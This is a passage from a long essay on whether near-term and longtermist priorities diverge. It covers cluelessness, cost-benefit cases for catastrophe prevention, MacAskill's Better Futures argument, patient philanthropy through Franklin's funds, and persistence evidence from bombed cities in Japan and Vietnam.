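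Thorstad's doubts apply to that response as well, since preventing extinction may also backfire. A reader of the talk similarly complained that they often couldn't tell longtermist projects from well-meant schemes that had failed or done harm, because nobody can measure the results in time. The reader suggested hedging, for instance by giving to a family planning charity as well as to bednets. This might offset the effect on population, but the reader had no similar remedy for the economic effects.

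### Whether ignorance cancels out

Much of the disagreement is about how to represent ignorance. Suppose bednets do 10 more units of near-term good than the alternative, and will make the long term either 1,000 units better or 1,000 units worse. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the expected long-term effect is zero, and bednets are the better choice because of the 10 extra units of near-term good.

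The balance has to be quite exact, though. If the chance of the bad outcome is 50.5%, the expected long-term loss is 10 units, which cancels the near-term gain. If a billion units are at stake in the long term, a chance of 50.0000005% is enough to cancel it. Thorstad is right that imperfect symmetry can still produce a lot of cancellation, but when the stakes are this high, the remainder may outweigh the near-term gain, so he again needs independent reasons to think very large effects are unlikely.

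Greaves explores a different approach, in which people facing complex cluelessness should use a range of probabilities. If the chance that bednets make the long term better could reasonably be anything from 40% to 60%, the expected long-term effect lies between minus 200 and plus 200. Adding the 10 units of near-term good gives a range from minus 190 to plus 210. Bednets are better than the alternative on some reasonable probabilities and worse on others, so the near-term benefit no longer determines which to choose.

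Thorstad concedes that complete symmetry may be the wrong assumption in such cases. But he points to Greaves's own observation that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, yet most people manage without feeling paralysed. He thinks a natural explanation is that near-term effects usually outweigh long-term ones in expectation, so people can be very unsure about the distant future and still be confident about which option is better.

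Greaves suggests another explanation, that people get used to making somewhat arbitrary choices. Most people choosing a job probably aren't thinking about the year 3000, so their confidence is weak evidence of how the choice will affect it. Thorstad's better reply may be that effects like those on population could fade, as they would if Malthus was right about natural resources.

### Setting near-term priorities on their own

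If Thorstad is right, a health ministry choosing between preventing blindness and treating worms can usually ignore the far future. Either programme will change who is alive in 2300, so the long term does depend on the choice. But if the ministry can't predict which programme would make the world better in 2300, it can separate its near-term priorities from its long-term ones and rank the programmes by their effects over the next few decades.

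Near-term effects can decide between the programmes only if the expected long-term difference between them is smaller than the near-term difference. This is a stricter test than having no swamping option. If the programmes do 100 and 99 units of near-term good, an expected long-term advantage of 5 units for the second would reverse the ranking, even though 5 is small compared with 100. The ministry can ignore the long term more safely when one programme is clearly better for people now.

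When the finance ministry divides money between the health ministry and a search for asteroids, it can't assume that long-term effects are too uncertain to count, because those of the asteroid search may be fairly predictable. Thorstad's argument therefore supports separate priorities within many near-term budgets but doesn't determine how large those budgets should be.

Greaves's view leads to a weaker kind of independence. The health ministry could still find out which programme was better for the next few decades, but it might have no idea which was better overall. Under one rule she considers, an option is permissible unless another does better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Both programmes could then be permissible, and the ministry would be free to choose by near-term effects, but it could not defend its choice by saying that a good long term depends on it.

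## The view that preventing catastrophe is justified on both grounds

Uncertainty about the distant future matters less when a project is also worth funding for people alive today. A pandemic that ended humanity would kill about 8 billion people, so even someone who cares only about the next few decades has a strong reason to prevent it.

Scott Alexander argues in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that people who want to prevent catastrophes should usually leave the far future out of their case. Listeners may doubt that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people alive now, but they already agree that it would be bad if "you and everyone you know" died.

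Alexander accepts that the two ways of thinking can lead to different choices. He imagines choosing between lifting 1 billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option equals saving 100 million lives. Someone who ignored later generations would be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander had to invent the guaranteed escape from poverty to make the numbers match, and he doubts that real donors face such choices.

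Alexander also gives a more realistic comparison. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 7 billion people is worth 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. So spending $30 million on preventing extinction saves more living people only if it reduces the risk by more than one in a million. Alexander expects it could do much better, though he offers no evidence. On Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately cautious assumptions about AI, $30 million would reduce the risk by only about one in 3 million, so bednets would save more living people. A critic of *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* also expected catastrophes to be too hard to prevent for such work to compete with bednets on present lives alone.

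### The one-in-600 comparison

The near-term case seems strongest to people who think the danger is high. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The convergence post divides this by 100 to get an annual chance of dying of about 0.17%. It puts the annual risk of dying from malaria at 0.005%, about thirty times lower, and the risk of dying in a traffic accident in Britain at 0.0026%.

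Dividing by 100 is close enough, since a constant annual risk of about 1 in 550 would add up to one in six over a century. The mistake, as a commenter pointed out, is treating an existential catastrophe as everyone dying. Ord's definition also covers a permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and many people could survive either. *The Extinction Tournament*, another of Alexander's essays, makes the same mistake by calling Ord's figure a chance of extinction.

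Ord's definition also leaves out many deaths. A war that killed 5 billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt. Ord thinks there is about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, but only a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from one. Converting his one-in-six estimate of existential risk into a personal risk of death requires estimating how many people each kind of catastrophe would kill.

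The malaria figure appears to be a world average, since 0.005% of 8 billion people is about 400,000 deaths a year. A small child in a region with a lot of malaria faces a far higher risk, and an office worker in London faces almost none. The post also claims that the risk from global catastrophes is more than ten times that from any other big killer, but heart disease kills a share of the world's population each year that is similar to the post's figure for catastrophes.

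Ord's estimate is highly contested. He warned that his figure for each kind of risk could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers even this too confident, and suggests that people could reasonably be unsure how many zeros the numbers should have. It also notes that Ord never says exactly what his 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence" includes, although this accounts for more than half of the total. The estimates are also several years old. Ord later revisited four of the biggest risks in *The Precipice Revisited* because people kept asking him how they had changed.

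Other forecasters have given much lower numbers than Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a 2022 tournament in which the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a good record of predicting events over short periods, gave 1%. Spread evenly over the 78 years, 1% is about 1 in 7,800 a year, or two and a half times the malaria figure. Both groups thought smaller catastrophes were more likely. The experts gave them a 20% chance and the superforecasters 9%.

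### A government's cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use a method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war gives a 17% chance over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. With a world population below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill more than half of all people, so an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years. They say this is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

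This partly repeats the earlier mistake, because Ord's figure for AI may include futures in which few people die. But his figure for pandemics leaves out pandemics that would kill billions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects, so the total could be too low or too high.

They then propose a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They estimate the total cost at about $320 billion over ten years and round this up to $400 billion. They assume that the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

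That would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They price these lives using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure is also $7 million, and at that value, saving 181,500 lives is worth $1.27 trillion.

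Agencies also discount later benefits. At 7% a year, if the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, the $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion, which is still more than the cost. About 80% of the $646 billion, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if later generations are given no weight.

The table compares this cautious case with the figures Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable.

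| | Cautious case | More reasonable figures |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk over the decade | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | about 917,000 |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Cost | $400 billion | $400 billion |
| Benefit divided by cost | 1.6 | 20 |

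The argument depends on how much the package reduces risk, which Shulman and Thornley assert without demonstrating. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that fit what people know about the present one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar that the package plausibly meets, but admit that they lack the space to defend the claim fully.

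If the true danger were a tenth as large, the package would probably achieve about a tenth as much. Its benefit would fall to $65 billion in the cautious case, far below the cost, and to about $805 billion on the more reasonable figures, still twice the cost. So the argument can hold even at a much lower estimate of the danger, but only if the package removes a substantial share of that danger.

Their case for the pandemic measures involves less guesswork. COVID cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and the world has had roughly one pandemic that bad per century. If a government could reduce the annual risk from 1% to 0.8%, spending up to $32 billion a year would be worthwhile, and these measures would cost less than that. The 1% figure is based on only one or two pandemics, but that is still better evidence than a forecast of something that has never happened.

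Passing this test doesn't make the package the best way to help people now. A 0.1-point reduction saves about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. Even a 0.5-point reduction would cost $16,000 per life, four times the cost of saving one with bednets. On these figures, a donor who cared equally about all living people would buy nets, unless the cheapest measures in the package did much better than the average. However, $400 billion is more than could be spent on nets at that price. For a US government that mainly protects its own citizens, the package would cost about $2.2 million per American life saved, well below the $7 million.

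### The pandemic record

If preventing catastrophe is so clearly in living people's interests, it is hard to see why governments need persuading. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. COVID then killed more than a million Americans. President Biden's 2023 budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for biological threats, but the laws that Shulman and Thornley cite provided little of it. The PREVENT Pandemics Act included only about $2 billion in new spending, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion from the bill that became the Inflation Reduction Act. Both laws are American and date from 2022, so they don't show what other governments did or what the United States has spent since.

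Shulman and Thornley explain this as a problem of incentives. Almost everyone gains a little from a safer world, but anyone who campaigns for it bears a large share of the burden. Politicians have little reason to take up the cause while voters know so little about the danger. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists could help because they are willing to work for other people's benefit. This is a reasonable reply, but it means concern for the far future may still be needed to get governments to do things that would be worthwhile even without that concern.

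William MacAskill's reply to Alexander's essay complicates its advice about persuasion. He said that in message tests by the research group Rethink, the public liked appeals to future generations about as much as warnings about existential risk. One of the best-performing messages was about making a good future for "the children of their children". Another reader objected that two of the three messages MacAskill quoted were mostly about risk, which supports Alexander.

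### Whether the shared work is already crowded

A project that helps both the living and their descendants has two groups of potential supporters, so other people may already have done the most useful parts of it. Greaves and Tarsney cite the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's proposal that scientific knowledge grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount of knowledge. Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that work on many other problems follows a similar pattern.

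If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already in a field, the next dollar achieves a hundredth as much in a field with $3 billion as in an equally promising one with $30 million. Even if the smaller field were only a tenth as promising, the next dollar would do ten times as much good there. A longtermist might therefore do better to fund something that living people have no reason to pay for.

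The pandemic record is evidence against this, because the United States didn't spend much on preparedness even though it would benefit living people. According to Shulman and Thornley, much of what it did spend was also poorly suited to the most extreme biological threats. Health care receives enormous sums overall, but a system for spotting engineered viruses in wastewater may still be short of money. A donor has to check how much each project already receives, because a project with a good case for funding may not have been funded.

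Funders who focus only on the long term can also run short of specialised projects. The convergence post reported that this was happening to longtermists with large budgets, and suggested that their last dollar might go to something that simply made the near future better.

### Where the two grounds part

MacAskill thinks that any agreement between near-term and long-term priorities is "very fragile" and could easily change as more money goes into reducing existential risk. The two already rank risks differently on Ord's estimates. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which would kill billions of people, at 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 3%. But he estimates that an engineered pandemic is about thirty times as likely as a nuclear war to destroy humanity's long-term prospects. Someone concerned with people alive today might therefore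 put nuclear war first, while a longtermist would usually put pandemics first. Shulman and Thornley add that even a nuclear war people recovered from could leave them more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes, which narrows the gap between the two rankings.

The two grounds differ far more over refuges, large shelters where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refuge costs $1 billion and holds 1,000 people, and that there is a 1% chance this century of a disaster that kills everyone outside. The refuge would save ten present lives in expectation, at $100 million each, and fail any normal cost-benefit test. But if the survivors had a one in ten chance of rebuilding civilisation, it would also reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With 10^14 future people, that reduction is worth 100 billion lives in expectation.

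Shulman and Thornley answer that governments should count what citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, this would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges. They see some hope in a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That rose to 50% when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But agreeing with a survey question costs nothing, and people who did pay for refuges would mostly do so for the sake of the far future.

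Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government that stuck to this policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because the best measures pass the test anyway and each one leaves less risk for the next to reduce. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding safer research after early detection would reduce it by only another 0.25.

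The remaining risk could still matter enormously to a longtermist. Suppose a second package costs $400 billion and reduces the chance of a global catastrophe by only 0.05 percentage points. On the cautious figures, its benefit is about $323 billion, so the government would reject it. But if one in ten of those catastrophes would be existential, the package would save 5 billion future lives in expectation, at $80 each, on the restricted estimate of 10^14 people. Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think longtermists should commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. They argue that longtermists owe their fellow citizens that respect, and that people who feared heavy sacrifices might otherwise refuse to work with them.

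The two grounds can also conflict over when to accept a risk. MacAskill worries that people who care only about the present generation may decide that advanced AI would benefit them enough to justify the risk. Suppose a new technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone but would otherwise give each living person five more years. If people have 40 years left on average, the risk shortens their remaining lives by 0.4 years in expectation, so they should want the technology soon. If waiting fifty years would halve the risk, most of them would die before they could benefit, but humanity's chance of surviving would rise by half a percentage point. Even on the restricted estimate, that is 500 billion lives in expectation.

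## Whether a precondition deserves the next unit of money or effort

A household with a working tap would pay almost nothing for another bucket of water, even though its members would die without any. The marginal value of water to them is tiny despite its enormous total value.

The claim that a good long term depends on the near term is about the total value of things like farms, courts and hospitals. If they all closed tomorrow, there would be no future to improve. But a minister or donor only decides where a little more money should go, and the best choice depends on whether something the future needs is in short supply now.

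### A worked budget

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A society has 100 units of money to divide between near-term work, n, and long-term work, l, and the value of its future is proportional to

n^0.1 × l^0.3

If either n or l is zero, the society's future is worth nothing, so both kinds of spending are preconditions. They are also complements, because doubling n makes the next unit of l worth about 7% more, and doubling l makes the next unit of n worth about 23% more. They still compete, because the society can spend each unit only once.

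The best split is 25 units for near-term work and 75 for long-term work, which matches the ratio of the two powers. The last column of the table compares how much good a very small extra sum would do in each use.

| Near-term / long-term spending | Value of the future (best possible = 100) | Where a little more money does more good |
|---|---|---|
| 99 / 1 | 31 | Long-term work, by 297 times |
| 75 / 25 | 80 | Long-term work, by 9 times |
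| 50 / 50 | 95 | Long-term work, by 3 times |
| 25 / 75 | 100 | Equal |
| 1 / 99 | 79 | Near-term work, by 33 times |

The future depends on near-term work in every row. When the split is 99 to 1 in favor of near-term work, abandoning that work would still destroy everything, but adding a little more achieves almost nothing. When the split is 1 to 99, near-term work clearly deserves the next unit. Long-term work is also a precondition in every row, so a rule that preconditions always come first would require putting both first.

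The best choice for one donor can differ from the best split for a whole society. If everyone else splits their money 99 to 1 in favor of the near term, a donor with one spare unit should give all of it to long-term work, even though a quarter of the society's money should go to the near term. The advantage of long-term work shrinks as other donors do the same. At 90 to 10, an extra unit does 27 times as much good in long-term work as in near-term work. Greaves and Tarsney's minimal longtermism, which asks for only a modest shift in spending, relies on this kind of reasoning.

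Nobody knows which row is closest to the real world, or what the powers should be. Swapping the powers would make the best split 75% for near-term work and 25% for long-term work. But if the current split were 99 to 1, a little more money for long-term work would still do 33 times as much good as the same amount for near-term work.

The two kinds of work could also depend on each other more tightly. A hospital with six surgeons and four anaesthetists can run only four operations at once, so a seventh surgeon adds nothing. If the scarcer kind of work limits the total in the same way, the best split is 50 to 50. At 60 to 40 in favour of near-term work, another unit of near-term work adds nothing, while another unit of long-term work adds a great deal. So if long-term work achieves nothing without a healthy near term, that is a reason to fund whichever kind is scarcer, which may be the long-term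 work.

The formula also leaves out the good that near-term spending does for people alive now, who matter whatever happens later. Suppose each unit of near-term spending also does good worth 0.4% of the best possible future. The best near-term share of the budget then rises from 25% to roughly 50%. But if the near term already gets 99%, a little more money would still do over 20 times as much good in long-term work as in near-term work.

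A strong longtermist would say 0.4% per unit is far too high, because it makes 50 units of near-term spending worth a fifth of the entire future. If all 100 units together did near-term good worth only a thousandth of the best possible future, the best split would move by about a twentieth of a unit. So the near term's own value can change the best split a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much is at stake in the long term.

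### Survival and the quality of what follows

Survival is the strictest precondition, and many longtermists put it first. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) questions whether it should come first. He multiplies the chance that humanity survives this century by the quality of the future if it does, measured as a share of the best feasible future. He counts a takeover by AI systems that create nothing of value as a failure to survive, even if some people live through it.

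As an illustration close to his own views, MacAskill supposes that survival is 80% likely and that a surviving world achieves 10% of what is possible. The expected value of the future is then

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

If the chance of survival is 80% and the surviving world would be 10% as good as it could be, the expected value is 0.08 on a scale where 1 is certain survival in the best possible world. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Even raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

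These gains would come from solving each problem completely, which no donor can do. When two quantities are multiplied, the next pound should go to whichever one it would raise by the larger percentage. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 84% makes the expected future 5% better, and so does raising quality from 10% to 10.5%, so a donor would need to know which costs less.

In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) roughly guess that poor quality is a problem about 100 times as large as the risk of not surviving and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. Taken at face value, these guesses make work on quality about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. MacAskill and Trammell claim only that the two are at least comparable in priority, and they say that if their case fails, it is probably because quality is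 too hard to improve.

A company or a single country can stockpile protective equipment without anyone else's agreement, but deciding how nations should share resources beyond the solar system would probably require a treaty, and few people care about the question yet. MacAskill and Trammell reply that work on AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago, until years of research and new organisations made it practical. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and many people had reason to support that work to protect their own lives.

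Some readers of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) thought he was too optimistic about survival. One, who works full-time on making advanced AI pursue the goals people intend, argued that nobody who had studied the details could put the chance of disaster below 10%. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who are very pessimistic. But making survival certain gains more than raising the surviving world's quality to 100% only if the chance of survival is lower than that world's expected quality. If quality would be 10%, survival would have to be less than 10% likely. A critic could make a stronger case by arguing that quality will be high, since at 60% quality, survival would only have to be less than 60% likely.

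Another reader pointed out that survival could be bad if the future contains huge numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. If the expected quality were minus 10%, making survival certain would lower the expected value by 0.02. MacAskill agreed that this is a reason to work on quality, and that particular projects to improve it could easily go wrong. For example, legal rights might protect digital minds from abuse but leave humans hopelessly outnumbered. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, explained that they had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they did not think such futures very unlikely.

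*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes the same complaint about negative futures, and adds that his reasoning could make quality astronomically more important than survival. If the quality of the future is the product of hundreds of factors, the average future might achieve only 10^−20 of what is possible. A hundred independent factors averaging 0.63 would give a figure that low. But improving quality would matter astronomically more than ensuring survival only if all hundred factors were perfected at once. Perfecting one would make the future only 59% better, compared with 25% for making survival certain.

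MacAskill and Trammell also argue that the worlds people manage to save may be worse than average. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. The average quality is 10%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the world is 95% likely to be the badly run one, so its expected quality is only

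0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

Saving it is therefore worth about a fifth of what the average suggests. One reader objected that danger and quality could go together. Competition between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, but it also makes AI more dangerous. A single world government might be safer but worse to live under. MacAskill replied that he felt torn, because he shared the instinct in favour of competition but doubted that its past success was a good guide to a world with advanced AI.

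Several readers noted that surviving this century doesn't guarantee surviving the next. MacAskill answered that later dangers reduce the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. If humanity had a 50% chance of lasting beyond the century, the two gains would fall to 0.36 and 0.01, and the first would still be 36 times the second.

The most practical objection is that few projects clearly serve only one of the two aims, as jackva argues in *jackva's quick takes*, a set of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. MacAskill himself agreed that a nuclear war could do lasting harm without causing extinction, because it would destroy many of the leading democracies, so preventing one would improve both survival and quality. If a project raises survival by 1% and quality by 2%, it makes the expected future about 3% better, and nobody has to decide which aim the project was for.

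### Giving now or in a hundred years

Donors have a harder time avoiding a choice between the near term and the long term when doing more good later requires helping nobody now. One example is patient philanthropy, which means investing money for decades or centuries before giving it away. Its best-known defender is the economist Philip Trammell.

At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $13,150 in a century. If there is also a 1% chance each year of losing the whole fund, it has about a 37% chance of lasting that long, so the expected sum is about $4,800. The 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* raises the possibility that humanity destroys itself before the fund spends anything. War, theft or a new law could also wipe out the fund.

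Such a fund can't exist without courts, banks and living people, so the dependence claim is true of it. That is a reason to lower the expected sum from $13,150 to $4,800, which is still 48 times the original gift. The yearly chance of loss would have to be almost 5% before the expected sum fell below the original $100.

Protecting what the fund depends on may still be worthwhile. Suppose a foundation with $1 billion could cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% by paying now for better courts or safer laboratories. The expected size of its fund in a century would rise by about 11%, so it should be willing to spend up to $96 million on this. By the same reasoning, a donor with $100 should be willing to spend up to $9.60, but that would not noticeably improve the courts.

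Trammell also takes other donors into account. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models people who want to fund the same public good but differ in how much they prefer earlier benefits. In the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing early on, and impatient donors spend nothing later. If a patient donor paid for a clinic this year, an impatient one might spend less on clinics.

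Patient donors do not have to wait forever to spend. In *Phil Trammell*, a forum discussion of the interview, Trammell considered a narrow cause that interests only one other donor, who is about as impatient as most people. If the two start with equal sums, he thought the patient donor should begin spending after about fifty years. A patient donor who wanted to raise human consumption in general would have to wait until the fund was a large share of the world's wealth, which might take 1,000 years.

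Trammell admitted that such a fund would probably never reach that point, though he still thought waiting had the highest expected value. A fund with a 1% chance of being lost each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. A donor would have to be very confident in expected value as a guide to leave people without help for those odds.

Trammell doubted that the COVID-19 emergency was a good reason to spend early, according to a post introducing the interview. He expected most of the damage to come within a few years, so governments and impatient donors would be happy to pay for the response. He may have trusted them too much, since the United States later spent little on preparing for the next pandemic.

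### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin tried something similar in his *Codicil to his Will* (1789), which left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He had previously meant the £2,000 to help make the Schuylkill River navigable, but learned that nobody was likely to begin the work for many years. The cities were to lend the money at 5%, in sums of £15 to £60, to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship, and lend it out again as the borrowers repaid it.

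Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, growing it to £4,061,000. He admitted that it might be "a vain fancy" to expect the plan to run without interruption.

Both funds survived, but neither grew as fast as Franklin had hoped. *Ben's Life and Will* converts his forecast for the first century to about $582,000 for each city. In 1887, three years before the century ended, Boston had about $328,000 and Philadelphia about $71,000, according to Mental Floss' *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia a Fortune*. Boston's fund had grown by roughly 4.5% a year and Philadelphia's by roughly 2.9%, which left Boston with more than four times as much.

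By 1990 the two funds were worth a combined $6.5 million (Butterfield, 1990, *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*). Franklin had forecast about $36 million, at the exchange rate used for the first century. Neither figure allows for inflation.

Boston's fund grew larger than Philadelphia's partly because it helped fewer of the people Franklin had in mind. The historian Bruce Yenawine told the newspaper columnist DeLeon (1993) that Boston had put most of its money into "a savings company for the rich", while Philadelphia had concentrated on lending to individuals. Yenawine thought Philadelphia was closer to what Franklin wanted. Philadelphia's fund made loans to hundreds of people over two centuries, and its final balance does not include the good those loans did.

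The rules also became outdated. Mental Floss reports that by 1884 only three people were using Boston's fund for its intended purpose, because apprenticeships had become rare. After the first hundred years, Bostonians argued until 1904 about how to spend their share, and eventually used it to found a trade school. When the second instalment fell due, the school went to court over it and won $4.5 million in 1994. Philadelphia's mayor suggested a large party with Aretha Franklin, but part of the city's money helped high-school graduates train for trades.

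A later attempt shows that the law can end such a plan. In 1936 Jonathan Holden put $2.8 million into trusts, some of which were to run for up to 1,000 years. The share meant for Pennsylvania alone would have grown to $424 trillion, but the courts made the trusts pay out every year instead.

Franklin's example therefore only partly supports Trammell. It shows that a fund can last 200 years and still do some good, but people remember Franklin's two funds partly because they lasted, so they are weak evidence of how likely other funds are to do the same. It is also impossible to tell whether spending £2,000 to help people in 1790 would have done more good than $6.5 million did after 1990.

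### Reasons to spend now

A larger sum in the future is worth waiting for only if helping people doesn't become much more expensive. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on malaria nets today saves 0.025 lives. The $4,800 expected a century from now would save more than that unless the cheapest way to save a life then cost over $190,000 in today's money. That could well happen if the world eliminates malaria and the other diseases that are cheap to prevent.

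Later recipients will also probably be richer. With 2% growth a year, they will be about seven times as rich in a century. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, an extra dollar will do them about a seventh as much good, so $4,800 will be worth about as much as $660 today. With 3% growth, it will be worth about $250, which is still better than giving $100 now. But if extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, at the rate Trammell and Aschenbrenner used in their model of growth and risk, it will be worth only $57 at that growth rate.

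Poor people could also invest the money themselves. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion directly to poor people, who put it into a share fund that earns 7% a year until 2126. If they would rather spend it on food or a better roof, that suggests the money does more good now, at least for them. Trammell could fairly reply that people in 2126 have no say in what today's recipients choose, but a donor who relies on that reply overrides the wishes of very poor people for the sake of others who will probably be richer.

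Timing may matter more than the size of the fund for preventing catastrophes, because money that arrives in 2126 can't stop a disaster in 2050. If a dollar in 2126 removes only a hundredth as much danger as a dollar today, 48 times as much money will do about half as much good. If the danger becomes easier to reduce, waiting could look very good. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which defends waiting, concedes that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. *Patient vs urgent longtermism*, another forum post, tentatively advises longtermists to spend rather than save at present, even if they care most about the distant future, though its writer did not think the advice was robust.

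Early spending can also grow by attracting other people's money and effort. MacAskill and Trammell credit early work on AI safety with building the field that now employs people and absorbs large donations. If $100 spent on neglected research today eventually leads other people to put more than $4,800 into equally useful work, it does better than the patient fund. Most early research will not attract nearly that much, so a donor still has to judge which project might.

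## Whether present conditions leave lasting effects

Persistence means that a difference made now continues to make a difference later. One example is early research that keeps attracting money for decades. Anyone who funds a school for its long-term effects relies on persistence.

Economists have tested persistence mostly by studying disasters, because a bombing campaign is easier to date and measure than a good school.

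### Bombed cities in Japan and Vietnam

American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities during the Second World War and killed about 300,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) examined whether those cities stayed smaller by following 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. About 80% of the 303 suffered almost no bombing, so their growth shows how the bombed cities would probably have grown otherwise.

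For every 10% of growth that a city lost to bombing between 1940 and 1947, relative to other cities, it gained about 10.5% of extra growth by 1960. The typical city had therefore regained its old share of the population within 15 years of the war. When Davis and Weinstein adjusted for each city's prewar growth rate, the recovery looked a little slower, about three-quarters complete by 1960 and fully complete by 1965. Government reconstruction money explains very little of this recovery, since the four most heavily destroyed cities grew by 55 to 96% between 1947 and 1960 and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth.

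One explanation is that refugees went home, since only about 1% of residents had died in the average city with casualties. But the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, and both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, although Hiroshima took longer. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (2024) reports that Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years, although the bomb had destroyed the centre. In a later study of 114 cities, Davis and Weinstein found that the particular industries a city had before the war typically came back too.

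Davis and Weinstein think geography explains much of this. They compared population density in 39 Japanese regions at different times over 8,000 years. The regions' density rankings in 725 and 1998 have a correlation of 0.71, although Japan's population grew more than 25-fold in between. Coasts, rivers and plains attract people in almost any century, so the similarity between the rankings doesn't show that anyone's decisions in 725 had lasting effects.

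Miguel and Roland (2011) ran a similar test in a much poorer country in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*. About 70% of the American bombs, missiles and rockets fell on a tenth of Vietnam's 584 districts. In Quang Tri, the most heavily bombed province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped. Some economists would expect damage like this to cause a poverty trap, in which people become too poor to save and invest, and so stay poor.

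Simply comparing districts could mislead if the Americans tended to bomb poorer places. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border that foreign powers negotiated in 1954, to estimate the effect of bombing. Bombing was heaviest near the border, and the negotiators had not chosen its location based on the wealth of nearby districts. Their main estimate is that going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5. About 41% of people were poor that year. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew about one percentage point a year faster until 2002.

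These numbers warrant some caution. In *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”*, Miguel and Roland acknowledged that they had converted the locations of districts and provinces wrongly, which matters because their method relies on latitude. They published corrected tables.

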